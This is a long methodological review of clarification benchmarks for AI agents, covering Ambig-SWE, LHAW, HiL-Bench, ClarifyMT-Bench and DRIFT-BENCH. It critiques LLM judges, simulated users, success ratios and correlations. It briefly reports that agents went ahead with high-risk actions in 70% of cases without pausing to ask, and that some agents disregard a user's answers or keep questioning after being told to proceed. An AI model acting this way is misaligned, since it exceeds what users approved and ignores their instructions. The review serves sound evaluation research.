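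The published success rates understate this loss because each agent gets three runs. If the judge's mistakes were independent, the agent would receive all four answers in at least one run 97% of the time. But if the judge always rejects a certain phrasing and the agent always uses it, extra runs don't help.

When the judge accepts an irrelevant question, the agent gets credit and an answer it didn't ask for. People who later choose the agent because of its inflated score lose out.

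Trinh and colleagues say they set a higher target for precision than for recall because rejecting valid questions undermines the benchmark, while accepting irrelevant ones only modestly inflates scores. But this is an argument for high recall, since a judge can reject many valid questions and still have perfect precision. When the judge's recall on a task was below 80%, they did add more sample phrasings to the blocker records and retest until it exceeded 85%. Even at 85%, the agent with four good questions would receive all the answers in only about half of its runs.

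A better argument for high precision is that wrong acceptances reward agents for asking a lot of questions. The 97% precision also depends on the share of relevant questions in the test. If half were relevant, the judge wrongly accepted about 2.8% of the irrelevant ones. If an agent asked 50 questions and only four were relevant, the same error rates would lead the judge to accept 3.6 of the relevant questions and 1.3 of the others. About a quarter of the acceptances would then be wrong, and the agent would receive roughly one answer by luck.

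Trinh and colleagues don't report how many questions people labelled. If only 100 of them were relevant, the judge's true recall could plausibly be from 84% to 95%. They also combine database and code-repair tasks in one pair of figures, although questions about code may be harder to match.

Still, errors of this size can't explain the main results. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks. If the judge rejected 9% of its relevant questions and the agent never rephrased one, the correct figure would be about 67%, with a third of the blockers still unresolved. Small differences between agents are less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was two points lower than Claude Opus 4.6's, a gap that might arise because the judge matches one model's phrasing more readily.

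### Rating the quality of questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues scored interactions in Ambig-SWE by having GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 5, how specific and new the information in the user's answers was. This rates the agent's questions only indirectly. A sensible question scores badly if the user doesn't know the answer. A vague question can also score well because the user volunteers more than it asked for. For example, when Deepseek-v2 asked about the purpose and current implementation of a class called InheritDocstrings, the simulated user replied with the exact function call that was failing, so most of the credit for that answer probably belongs to the user.

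The user in these conversations was also GPT-4o, so the judge was rating its own model's writing. GPT-4o also wrote the shortened issues. If GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers as specific, every agent's score rises, and differences between agents become harder to see.

Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.58, while the more capable models all scored about 4. A score like this can identify an agent that asks poor questions, but it can't rank the better ones.

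Their other measure, the embedding distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), separates the models more, with results from 0.101 to 0.179. Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.136) and Claude Haiku 3.5 (0.135) fall in between. However, a wider spread doesn't make a measure more accurate, and this one still doesn't measure how useful the new information is.

Llama 3.1 70B came last on both measures, which is somewhat reassuring. But both measures used the same answers from the same simulated user, so they could share any error that user introduced.

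A judge can also rate the questions themselves. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) tested this with 200 conversations about supply chains. A typical conversation starts with a request such as "What is the forecast?", but the user wants next month's sales forecast for a particular product at a particular warehouse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled all three roles, asking the clarifying questions, playing the user, and scoring the whole conversation as judge. The judge also saw the complete request that the user had in mind.

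On average, the judge scored the questions 4.48 out of 5 for relevance, 4.25 for clarity and conciseness, and 4.15 for completeness, which measures how fully the model tried to obtain the missing details.

Zhao and colleagues checked only the completeness scores against human scoring. One of the researchers scored 50 of the conversations, and these scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the judge's. That is a good result, but correlation shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that always gave one point more than the human would correlate perfectly and still be wrong every time. The human rater also knew the scoring rules thoroughly, and other people might apply them differently. Zhao and colleagues call the check preliminary and plan to use several trained annotators.

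Completeness is probably one of the easier qualities to judge, because the judge can compare the questions with the details in the intended request and deduct a point for each omission. Relevance and clarity are more subjective, and the check doesn't cover them.

Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role could hide its weaknesses. In some conversations, the model asking the questions accepted "the upcoming summer month" as a date when the user meant June 2025. As judge, the same model had the intended request to compare with and marked these conversations as failures. Without that request, it might have overlooked the vagueness again. It has no such reference when it judges whether a question is clear, so it might give its own questions high marks even if people tend to find them confusing.

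### Labelling what went wrong

Some LLM judges read the record of a run and label its faults. Pu and colleagues gave one such judge seven categories of fault, each with three specific definitions to check. The table shows how often the judge found each category in runs where the agent asked at least one question, as a range across five models.

| Category | What the judge looks for | Share of runs |
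|---|---|---|
| Question quality | vague questions, several questions in one, or yes-or-no questions where detail is needed | 45–97% |
| Question targeting | questions that miss the important gap or concern something the agent could find alone | 35–47% |
| Under-clarification | too few questions, or untested assumptions | 21–31% |
| Over-clarification | repeated, unnecessary or excessive questions | 8–38% |
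| Misinterpreting the response | misunderstanding what the user said or implied | 8–30% |
| Integrating information | ignoring a correct answer, misapplying it or using only part of it | 7–15% |
| Timing and strategy | questions that come too late, too early or in a poor order | 0–4% |

GPT-5.2 had question-quality faults in 97% of these runs, but this doesn't mean that nearly all its questions were bad. Most faults in this category are compound questions, where the agent asks about several things at once. The judge's instructions count these as faults because they are hard for users to answer completely. People may indeed reply to the first part and forget the rest, but the simulated user on MCP-Atlas is told to answer every part it can, so a compound question does the agent little harm. Under Li, Wu and Chang's efficiency measure, asking everything in one message earns the highest possible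 score.

Some labels depend on another model's predictions. The judge looks for missed critical details only if Gemini 3 Flash, which created the variants, rated at least one deleted detail 0.5 or higher for criticality and 0.5 or lower for guessability. Pu and colleagues ran agents on the variants because such predictions can be wrong, but the judge's definitions don't use the results. The judge could therefore fault an agent for not asking about a detail that other agents managed without.

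Other labels depend on how well the agent did. One kind of over-clarification is asking too many questions for the improvement in performance they bring. An agent that asks three questions and then fails for an unrelated reason is more likely to get this label than one that asks the same questions and succeeds. This may partly explain why the judge found over-clarification in 46% of GPT-5.2's failed runs but 38% of all its runs with questions.

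The categories for what an agent does with an answer also overlap. Applying information to the wrong part of the task counts as an integration fault, but it also fits one of the definitions of misinterpreting the response. GPT-5.2 had integration faults in 15% of runs and misinterpreted the response in 30%, so between 30% and 45% of runs had at least one of these faults, depending on how many had both.

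Pu and colleagues don't report comparing any of these labels with human labels. The table is a reasonable guide to which faults to look for, but another team might define those faults differently and get different percentages.

Trinh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the failed runs in HiL-Bench, and they report an agreement of 0.928 between repeated runs of the judge. This figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

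kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance can lower agreement considerably. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), two people independently decided which items to keep from a set of ambiguous requests and clarifying questions. They agreed on 86% of the items, but kappa was only 0.60. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement, presumably because both people kept most of the items.

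A kappa of 0.928 is high, but it measures the judge's agreement with itself, not its accuracy. A judge that always mistakes a reasonable assumption for a fabrication could still agree with itself perfectly.

Trinh and colleagues also compared the judge with people less formally, by reviewing random samples of its labels and refining the definitions until they found no more systematic disagreements. This makes large, obvious errors less likely, but it doesn't produce an accuracy figure. Reviewers who see the judge's label first may also be inclined to accept it. A stronger test would be to have people label a fresh sample without seeing the judge's labels, then calculate kappa between the two sets of labels.

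Small errors matter because some of the groups are small. Claude Opus 4.6 had 20 alignment failures on database tasks with the question tool. Changing the label on one of them would lower its self-assessment rate from 40% to 35%, the same as GPT-5.3 Codex's.

### How the simulated user answers

The simulated user's replies determine how much information the agent gets from each question. The table compares the replies it would probably give under the instructions in each of three benchmarks.

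| What the agent asks | Ambig-SWE | LHAW | HiL-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad question, such as "Is there anything else I should know?" | possibly several details from the report | probably the deleted detail | "irrelevant question" |
| About two gaps in one message | both answers | both answers | one answer |
| About something the user has no record of | "I don't have that information" | the user isn't sure, or tells the agent to use its judgment | "irrelevant question" |

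In Ambig-SWE, the user has the report, the developers' discussion and a list of the files that need changing, and may share anything directly related to the question. An agent can therefore learn a lot from a vague question. This raises success rates for all agents that ask, and probably helps those that ask vague questions the most, because precise questions would have got the details anyway.

Agents in the full-information runs get the report and the discussion, but not the list of files. An agent that asks for file locations can therefore receive information that a full-information agent has to find alone. This means the full-information score is not strictly an upper limit, although all six models did better with full information than with questions.

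The simulated user in LHAW has even more information about what the agent needs. Pu and colleagues give the model that plays the user, GPT-4.1 by default, both the complete and the shortened request, along with a list of the deleted details. They instruct it to find what is missing and supply the exact values. Real users usually don't know what they left out. With the simulated user, an agent only has to ask something in the right area, so LHAW's scores with a user depend more on whether an agent asks than on how well it words the question.

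For MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues tightened these instructions. The user may provide only what the original request states explicitly, and must not guess or explain how to do the task. This reduces the risk that the user will make up an answer or solve part of the task for the agent.

They also run the simulated user at a temperature of 0.7, which varies the model's wording. This makes the replies sound more natural, but two agents that ask the same question might receive answers of different quality. Some of the variation between runs therefore comes from the simulated user.

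HiL-Bench avoids this variation because its user can only return a recorded resolution or the fixed rejection, "irrelevant question". It also separates precise questions from vague ones much more sharply. But the rejection can mislead an agent that asks a broad question about a real gap. It suggests that the matter isn't important, so the agent might reasonably stop looking, whereas "I don't have that information" would indicate that the agent must decide for itself.

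The user in HiL-Bench gives a complete, correct and unambiguous answer to every accepted question. None of the three benchmarks deliberately tests what an agent does when the user's reply doesn't resolve the question.

### Users who are vague, wrong or unwilling

Luo and colleagues built ClarifyMT-Bench around such replies. It contains 6,120 conversations that start with an ambiguous request, such as "Help me write a report", and a clarifying question. A language model then plays six types of user: those who answer precisely, answer vaguely ("Sort of, I guess"), change the subject, contradict themselves ("It's urgent. No rush actually"), state something false or refuse to clarify.

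After each reply, the model under test must either ask again or answer the original request. Luo and colleagues generally count answering as correct if the user was precise or refused to say more, and asking again as correct for the other four types. The ten models they tested tended to answer too soon and did worse as conversations grew longer.

Simulated users that give vague answers or refuse to answer can reveal mistakes that an ask rate can't capture. An agent might ask a good first question, receive "Sort of, I guess" and proceed as if the matter were settled. Ambig-SWE's detection test would still count that agent as having noticed the gap. Refusals can reveal the opposite mistake, where an agent keeps pestering the user with questions after being told to get on with the work.

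The correct choice is less certain for some types of reply. A vague reply might be enough for a simple request. A model can spot a false statement such as "Paris is the capital of Germany", but it can't tell when a user gives the wrong budget by mistake. If all six types of reply are equally common, a model that always asks again would be right about two-thirds of the time, so high accuracy doesn't prove good judgment. The kappa of 0.60 concerns the selection of requests and questions, not whether the simulated replies are realistic or the choices labelled correct are right.

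ClarifyMT-Bench tests only conversation. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate computer systems, query databases and call online services. They started with tasks that at least two of three models could complete, then introduced faults into the requests. A fault might obscure the user's goal, add a false assumption, remove or change a value, or make the wording ambiguous.

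Their simulated users follow five decision-making styles from psychology. The rational user is precise and expects precise questions. The intuitive user answers from vague feelings, the dependent user defers to the agent ("What do you think would work best here?"), the avoidant user hesitates to give details, and the spontaneous user is in a hurry. Every user, even a difficult one, knows the original goal and steers the agent towards it while staying in character.

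Bao and colleagues report that success fell by about 40% when requests contained faults. They measure the benefit of asking as the average difference in success on the same faulty tasks with and without clarification:

clarification gain = average of (success with clarification − success without)

This gain varied with the type of user, the type of fault and the environment. Clarification helped agents in systems they could inspect, such as databases and file systems, but made them less successful with online services whose inner workings they couldn't see.

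Bao and colleagues attribute the harm to long conversations overloading the agent's context. Vague replies from the user may be another cause. An agent with access to a database can combine a vague reply with what it finds there. If the user wants "the recent orders", for example, the agent can look at the dates and offer a sensible range. An agent calling an online service has less to go on, so a vague reply may leave it no better informed and with fewer steps left to finish the task. Running the same service tasks with a user who always answers precisely would help separate the two explanations. If the harm disappeared, vague replies would be the more likely cause.

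Agents went ahead with high-risk actions in 70% of cases instead of pausing to clarify. If an agent acts before asking, the simulated user cannot affect the result, however realistic it is.

### Checking simulated users against people

The checks on simulated users mostly test whether they follow instructions. Before their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues watched 20 trial conversations and revised the simulated user's instructions until it behaved as they intended. This makes the experiment more reliable, but it doesn't show that people would give similar replies. The human labels in HiL-Bench have the same limitation, because they record which questions are relevant but not how a person would have answered them.

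Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones. They say its purpose is only to give agents a controlled way to obtain the missing information, not to imitate real users. The design is sound for testing whether an agent can use information once it has it, but it gives weaker evidence of how much the agent would achieve with the person who wrote the bug report. That person might reply two days later, misremember the error message or ignore the question.

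Real users could also be more helpful than HiL-Bench's simulated user, which never offers a hint in reply to a vague question. The benchmark's scores could therefore underestimate how well some agents would do with people. Scores from simulated users could be too high or too low, depending on the benchmark.

Researchers could compare simulated users with people by reusing questions that agents have already asked. They could show people the complete request, the shortened one and the agent's questions, then count how often the people and the simulated users supply the missing detail in their replies. The people would know exactly what was missing, though, so they would be better informed than most users. A more realistic version would withhold the shortened request and let people assume that the agent had seen the complete one.

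## How is the use of answers measured?

Few benchmarks directly check whether an agent's finished work reflects what the user said. Instead, researchers usually compare how often the agent succeeds when it can question a simulated user, when it cannot ask questions, and when it has all the information from the start. If it does almost as well by asking as it does with full information, they conclude that it asks good questions and uses the answers well.

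Agents had to ask questions in Ambig-SWE's runs with a user. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues let the agent decide whether to ask, so some of their runs with a user contain no answers.

### Two ratios that look alike

Two ratios can summarise such a comparison, and they are easy to confuse:

relative performance = success with questions / success with full information

recovered share = (success with questions − success without) / (success with full information − success without)

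Relative performance is the agent's success as a fraction of its success with full information. The recovered share is the fraction of the success lost to missing information that the agent regains by asking. Toles and colleagues calculated this share in the same way for trivia questions. An agent that gains nothing from asking has a recovered share of zero, but its relative performance can still be high if it often succeeds by exploring and guessing.

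Pu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the MCP-Atlas variants with no one to ask, 78% with a simulated user, and 100% of the complete tasks. Its relative performance is therefore 78/100, or 78%, and its recovered share is (78 − 47)/(100 − 47) = 31/53, or 58%. The table gives both ratios for all five models, calculated from the published success rates.

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full information | Relative performance | Recovered share |
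|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 100% | 74% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 100% | 72% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 87% | 82% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 93% | 70% | 43% |

(LHAW's breakdown by type of gap gives Gemini 3 Pro 77% with questions instead of 72%, which would raise its recovered share to 57%.)

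The two ratios can differ widely. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the incomplete variants both with and without a user, so its recovered share is zero. It solved 96% of the complete tasks, so its relative performance is 82%, the same as on MCP-Atlas, where asking helped it a great deal.

Both ratios also depend on the full-information score. Claude Opus 4.5's 100% on MCP-Atlas is partly a selection effect, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks it had already solved. If it scored 90% in fresh runs on the complete tasks, its relative performance would rise to 87% and its recovered share to 72%, and it would overtake Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both.

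The recovered share becomes erratic when missing information barely lowers the agent's success rate. GPT-5.2 solved 19 of the 20 benign MCP-Atlas variants without a user and 17 with one, and it solved all 20 complete versions. The drop from 19 to 17 may be due to chance, but it makes the recovered share (17 − 19)/(20 − 19), or −200%.

An overall figure can also hide where the recovery happens. On the 50 outcome-critical variants, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 43 successes when information was missing and recovered 28 of them (65%) by asking. On the 30 divergent variants, it lost eight and recovered one.

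Pu and colleagues count a variant as solved if any of three runs succeeds, which overstates the performance of an agent that uses answers inconsistently. An agent that always gets the answer but applies it in only half of its runs would solve 88% of the variants by this count (1 − 0.5³), if it makes no other mistakes.

### What asking recovered on software issues

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report a relative performance of 89% for Claude Sonnet 4, about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. All six models, including Qwen 3 Coder, did significantly better with questions than without, and significantly better still with full information.

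The paper describes the 80% in two ways. In the discussion of the results, the models recover up to 80% "of the performance in the Full setting", which is relative performance. In the summary a page later, the figure is 80% "of the performance gap", which would be the recovered share.

The 80% must be relative performance, because other figures in the paper rule out it being the share of the gap recovered. The largest improvement the paper reports from asking is 74% over the score without questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of issues with questions, so it must have solved at least 22.8% without them (39.6/1.74). If it had recovered 80% of the gap, its full-information score would be at most 43.8%, and its relative performance would be at least 90%. However, the highest relative performance the paper reports for any model is 89%, for Claude Sonnet 4.

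If Claude Sonnet 3.5's relative performance is 80%, it would score about 49.5% with full information, and asking would have recovered at most 63% of the loss. A reader who takes the summary literally would therefore overestimate the recovered share by at least 17 percentage points.

The success rates behind some of these ratios are also uncertain. In discussing question quality, the paper reports that Qwen 3 Coder solved 46% of issues with questions and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.8%. Its table on file locations splits the same condition into issues where the agent obtained the locations and issues where it didn't. In that table, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67.2% of the first group and 60.8% of the second, while Qwen 3 Coder solved 52.4% and 55.4%. An overall rate has to lie between the rates of the two groups, so the two sets of numbers can't both be right. Weighting the groups by size gives about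 62% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 55% for Qwen 3 Coder. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 comes within about a percentage point of the rates quoted elsewhere in the paper, so the problem seems confined to the two newer models.

The 89% ratio implies a full-information score of 47% if Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.8% of issues with questions, or about 69% if it solved 62%. Its score without questions also comes from only 100 of the 500 issues, because the model explored so much in that condition that running all of them would have been expensive.

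Comparing the ratios across models is also risky because Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder had up to 100 steps per issue, while the older models had 30. Asking questions uses steps that an agent with full information can spend on the code. An older model may therefore have understood the answers but run out of steps before finishing the fix. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps with questions and 65 without, so a tight limit could have hurt its results too.

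The lowest scores are also based on few solved issues. Going by the file-location table, Deepseek-v2 solved about 7% of issues with questions and Llama 3.1 70B about 5%. The difference between their ratios, 59% and 54%, could come from two or three issues.

### Good questions or good use?

Neither relative performance nor recovered share separates getting an answer from using it. In a hypothetical example, two agents each solve 20% of tasks without questions and 80% with full information, and each task lacks one piece of information. The first agent obtains the answer on 60% of tasks and always uses it, while the second always obtains it but uses it only 60% of the time. Both solve 56% of tasks with questions, so both have a relative performance of 70% and a recovered share of 60%, although the first needs to ask better questions and the second needs to use the answers it gets.

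This problem is obvious in LHAW's figures. Claude Opus 4.5 asked a question in 73% of its MCP-Atlas runs, so it had no answer to use in the other 27%. Making questions compulsory removes that source of failure in Ambig-SWE, but the agent can still fail to ask about what matters.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues try to separate the two by comparing models that extracted similar amounts of information. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 were almost level on the embedding measure, yet Sonnet solved 39.6% of issues and Haiku 26.8%. They conclude that how models integrate information matters as much as how much they extract. But Haiku is a weaker coder and would solve fewer issues with the same information, however it got that information. Each model solved roughly 80% as many issues as it did with full information, which suggests a difference in coding ability. The researchers make much the same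 observation when they discuss relative performance.

Claude Sonnet 4's 89% calls for similar caution. The paper attributes it partly to a stronger ability to integrate answers, but the model also searched the code extensively and tried several solutions when it had no one to ask. Tasks it could solve that way count towards its relative performance even if the answers added nothing. The recovered share would remove this contribution, but it would still reflect both the quality of the questions and the use of the answers.

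### File locations as a test case

Ambig-SWE comes closer to measuring whether agents use a specific answer. Its simulated user supplies file locations on request. Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose this detail because it is useful on every issue, whereas the importance of other details is harder to judge. They compared success on issues where the agent obtained the locations with success on the other issues.

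| Model | Issues where it obtained locations | Solved without locations | Solved with locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% | +6.4 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 18.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% | −3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0% | 37.9% | 59.5% | +21.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 36.9% | +12.2 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30.7% | 4.6% | 13.2% | +8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% | +2.1 |

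Claude Sonnet 3.5 has the largest difference, more than 20 points. This comparison can't show whether the locations caused that difference, because they weren't assigned at random. The agent received them only if it asked, and it may have asked about a particular kind of issue.

The resulting bias could go in either direction. An agent that asks for locations when it doesn't know how to proceed would ask mostly on hard issues, which would make the locations look less useful than they are. But an agent might also ask when the shortened issue describes a specific malfunction and only the place is missing. Those issues may be easier, which would make the locations look more useful than they are. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained locations on only 9% of issues, so those issues could differ considerably from the rest.

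The models also asked about different issues, so their groups may contain different problems. The table therefore can't show that Claude Sonnet 3.5 uses locations better than Claude Haiku 3.5.

Qwen 3 Coder is the only model that did worse with the locations than without them. It searched the codebase again after receiving them, which the researchers describe as rigid behaviour and a waste of the exchange with the user. The records are good evidence that the answer didn't change how the agent searched.

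They are weaker evidence that the agent ignores users in general. The standard prompt for this condition contains an instruction to ask questions, followed by a suggestion to explore the repository to learn its structure. If Qwen 3 Coder's modified prompt kept that suggestion, the agent was partly following its prompt. Checking a bug reporter's claim about which file is at fault is also sensible if the search is quick. Repeating the search takes extra steps, but that doesn't explain why the agent would then solve fewer issues.

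Qwen 3 Coder's gap may be due to chance. The model obtained locations on at most 93 of the 500 issues, and solving three more of those would have closed the gap. Claude Sonnet 3.5's difference is probably too large to be chance, even with only about 45 issues in the smaller group, but the lack of randomisation is still a problem.

A small difference doesn't necessarily mean the agent used the answer poorly, either. Claude Sonnet 4 can usually find the right files itself, so telling it where they are saves some work but changes few results. File locations suit this kind of test because they are easy to track, but capable agents need them less than almost anything else the user knows.

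The locations matter more for Deepseek-v2, and they also affect its relative performance, because agents with full information don't receive them. Deepseek-v2 solved 4.6% of the issues for which it didn't obtain locations. If it had never obtained any and had solved all issues at that rate, its relative performance would have been about 38% instead of 59%. This is only a rough estimate of how much the locations may have helped, because it assumes that they caused the whole difference.

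Researchers could randomise the test by running each issue twice, once with a user who volunteers the locations and once with a user who doesn't have them. The agent's choice to ask would then no longer decide which group an issue falls into. Detecting a difference as small as Qwen 3 Coder's three points reliably would still take more than 4,000 runs per group if the groups contained different issues, though pairing runs on the same issue would reduce that number.

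### Cleaner tests

One way to isolate the use of answers is to look only at runs in which the agent obtained everything it needed. HiL-Bench would suit this well because its records show which blockers an agent resolved. As an invented example, suppose an agent resolves every blocker on 60 of the 150 database tasks and solves 48 of those 60. With full information from the start, it solves 54 of the same 60. Its success after asking is then 48/54, or 89%, of its full-information success, and poor questions can't explain the shortfall because the agent had all the answers.

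The full-information score used for comparison has to come from the same 60 tasks. An agent probably resolves all the blockers more often on simpler tasks, so its full-information score on all 150 tasks would be too low a standard. Researchers should also count single runs, because with pass@3 an agent might resolve two blockers in one run and the other two in another, without ever having all four answers at once.

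Trinh and colleagues report success rates with the question tool and with full information, but not for the runs in which an agent resolved every blocker. They note that Claude Opus 4.6 asks more questions but doesn't necessarily integrate the answers better. On code repair, it received only about 1.2 answers per task, while tasks had 3.6 blockers on average, so most of its failures there are weak evidence of how it uses answers.

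Another approach gives every agent the same answers, whatever it would have asked. Zhang and Choi did this for question answering, with clarifications from a separate model. For agents, researchers could send the details deleted from LHAW's prompts as a user message at a fixed point in the run. Agents could then differ only in how they used the message. HiL-Bench partly does this, since its answers have the same wording for every agent, but agents still resolve different blockers. In Ambig-SWE and LHAW, the answers vary with the question and the simulated user's phrasing.

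Comparing early and late delivery of the message could also show how much of the loss comes from failing to revise earlier work. If a detail arrives before the agent starts work, the agent only has to remember it. If it arrives after the agent has drafted a solution, the agent also has to undo whatever it built on the wrong assumption, which the agent that kept its old pit-stop query failed to do.

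Researchers can also check whether a particular answer was used in the finished work. Trinh and colleagues require each resolution to be specific enough for a machine to verify, such as a separator written "|via|" with no spaces. A script could check whether an agent that received this resolution used the separator. LHAW's data format has a field that links each deleted detail to the task's checkpoints. Pu and colleagues could therefore report how often agents passed the checkpoints that depend on a detail after the user supplied it. An agent that applied the answer but failed elsewhere would still get credit for using it. Their published evidence on the use of answers comes from the LLM judge, which labeled integration faults in 7–15% of runs with questions.

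A value in the finished work doesn't prove that the agent took it from the user. One LHAW task requires sky-blue header cells with the colour code #87CEEB, the standard web code for that colour. If only the code were missing, an agent could write it from memory and appear to have used the user's answer even if it had ignored it.

Researchers could determine whether an agent uses the answer it receives by changing that answer between runs. For example, they could tell the agent to use #87CEEB for the headers in one run and a different shade in another, then check whether the headers change to match. The CAmbigNQ study included a simple version of this test, checking whether a model's answer changed with the option the user picked. For agents, the test requires a second correct solution for every task, which is easy to produce for a colour code or a time limit but laborious for a software fix.

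The table shows how close the benchmarks come to these tests.

| Benchmark | Success when the agent has every answer | Same answers for all agents | Tracing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE | not reported | no | file locations, by comparing groups and reading runs |
| LHAW | not reported | no | judge's labels for integration faults |
| HiL-Bench | not reported, but its records allow it | same wording for each blocker, if the agent asks | not reported |
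| *AM-Bench* | not possible, as nobody replies | not possible | not possible |

Overall success rates from newer systems don't isolate how well agents use answers. *Ask or Assume?* reports that its multi-agent system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 69.4% of issues in an underspecified version of SWE-Bench Verified, significantly more than a single agent. One part of the system detects missing information and another writes the code. The improvement could come from noticing more gaps, asking better questions or applying the answers more carefully, and separating these effects would require the same tests.

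## How closely do stage scores follow task success?

If a stage score measures something that matters, agents that score higher on it should also finish more tasks. HiL-Bench (Trinh et al.) is the best place to check this because it reports success rates and question scores for ten models on the same 300 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved (pass@3) | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
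| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 50% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 49% | 40% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 42% | 23% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 48% | 39% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 29% | 62% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 25% | 53% | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 8% | 28% | 19% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7% | 12% | 41% | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 18% | 56% | 28% |

In June 2026, Trinh and colleagues' public leaderboard listed eight models, all of them in the table, so the latest model in the comparison is GPT-5.5.

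Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and a difference d between each model's two ranks, and no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Ranking the models by recall instead of success swaps three pairs of neighbours (GLM-5.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 with Grok 4.20, and MiniMax-M2.5 with GPT-5.3-Codex). The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/990, or 0.96. The next table lists this and the other correlations, all calculated from the published percentages.

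| Correlation with tasks solved | All tasks | Database | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker recall | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Ask-F1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Question precision | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.59 |

Recall follows success closely, but the benchmark's design makes this likely. An agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so one with low recall can't do well unless it gets around the design. The 0.96 is good evidence that the design worked, but it doesn't show that recall would predict success equally well on ordinary requests, where an agent can often guess a missing detail or manage without it.

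Precision has no such link to success, because an agent that wastes the user's time with irrelevant questions can still pass if it also asks the right ones. On database tasks, GPT-5.5 had almost twice the Ask-F1 of GLM-5.1 (59% against 31%) because far more of its questions concerned a blocker. But it solved fewer tasks (27% against 33%), and its recall was slightly lower. Ask-F1 combines precision and recall, so it penalizes irrelevant questions, which success rates ignore. It should therefore follow success less closely than recall does.

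A model that asks only when it is very sure of a gap will have high precision but leave most blockers unresolved, so the negative correlations for precision don't mean that well-aimed questions do harm. On code repair, 55% of Kimi K2.6's questions concerned a blocker, but the model resolved only 14% of the blockers and solved no tasks.

With only ten models, the correlations are uncertain. If the models were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.99 for recall, 0.4 to 0.96 for Ask-F1 and −0.8 to 0.5 for precision. But they aren't independent, since three come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The success rates are also uncertain by about five percentage points either way, and the leaderboard ranks Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro joint first. The precision figures are even less settled, since one version of the paper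 gives GPT-5.3-Codex's precision on database tasks as 25% in its main table and 55% in the table of ten models.

Stage scores and task success could also correlate across models because stronger models are better at everything, including asking. General ability probably isn't the main reason on database tasks, where the four models with published full-information scores solved 86% to 91% of tasks when given all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing.

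GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about the same share of tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much higher Ask-F1. In the leaderboard's commentary, Trinh and colleagues explain that GLM-5.1 asks fewer questions but turns the answers into finished tasks more efficiently. GLM-5.1 can't have asked fewer questions, because each question resolves at most one blocker. To resolve 42% of 3.8 blockers with 23% precision, it must have asked nearly seven questions per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked between four and five. GLM-5.1 may still use its answers better, but the success rates are so uncertain that the two models' true rates could easily differ by several points in either direction.

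All ten models ran in the same harness, SWE-Agent, and scores can change a great deal in a different one. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial and open-source harnesses. GPT-5.5 in Codex asked an average of 0.5 questions and solved 7% of tasks. When told that it must ask and would otherwise fail, it asked an average of 4.7 and solved 53%. With similar instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions on average and solved 12%. The GPT-5.5 results show asking and success again rising together, this time within one model, although the instructions may also have made the agent more careful in other ways.

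### Multiplying the chances

The design of HiL-Bench suggests a simple way to predict success from recall. If an agent has the same chance r of resolving each of k blockers, and the blockers are independent, then

P(resolves all blockers in one run) = r^k

P(does so in at least one of three runs) = 1 − (1 − r^k)³

Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in database tasks, which have four on average. At that rate, it should resolve all four in 14% of runs (0.61⁴), and in at least one of three runs on 36% of tasks. It actually solved 39% of tasks. The table applies the same calculation to every model.

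| Model | Recall, database tasks | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 40% | 39% |
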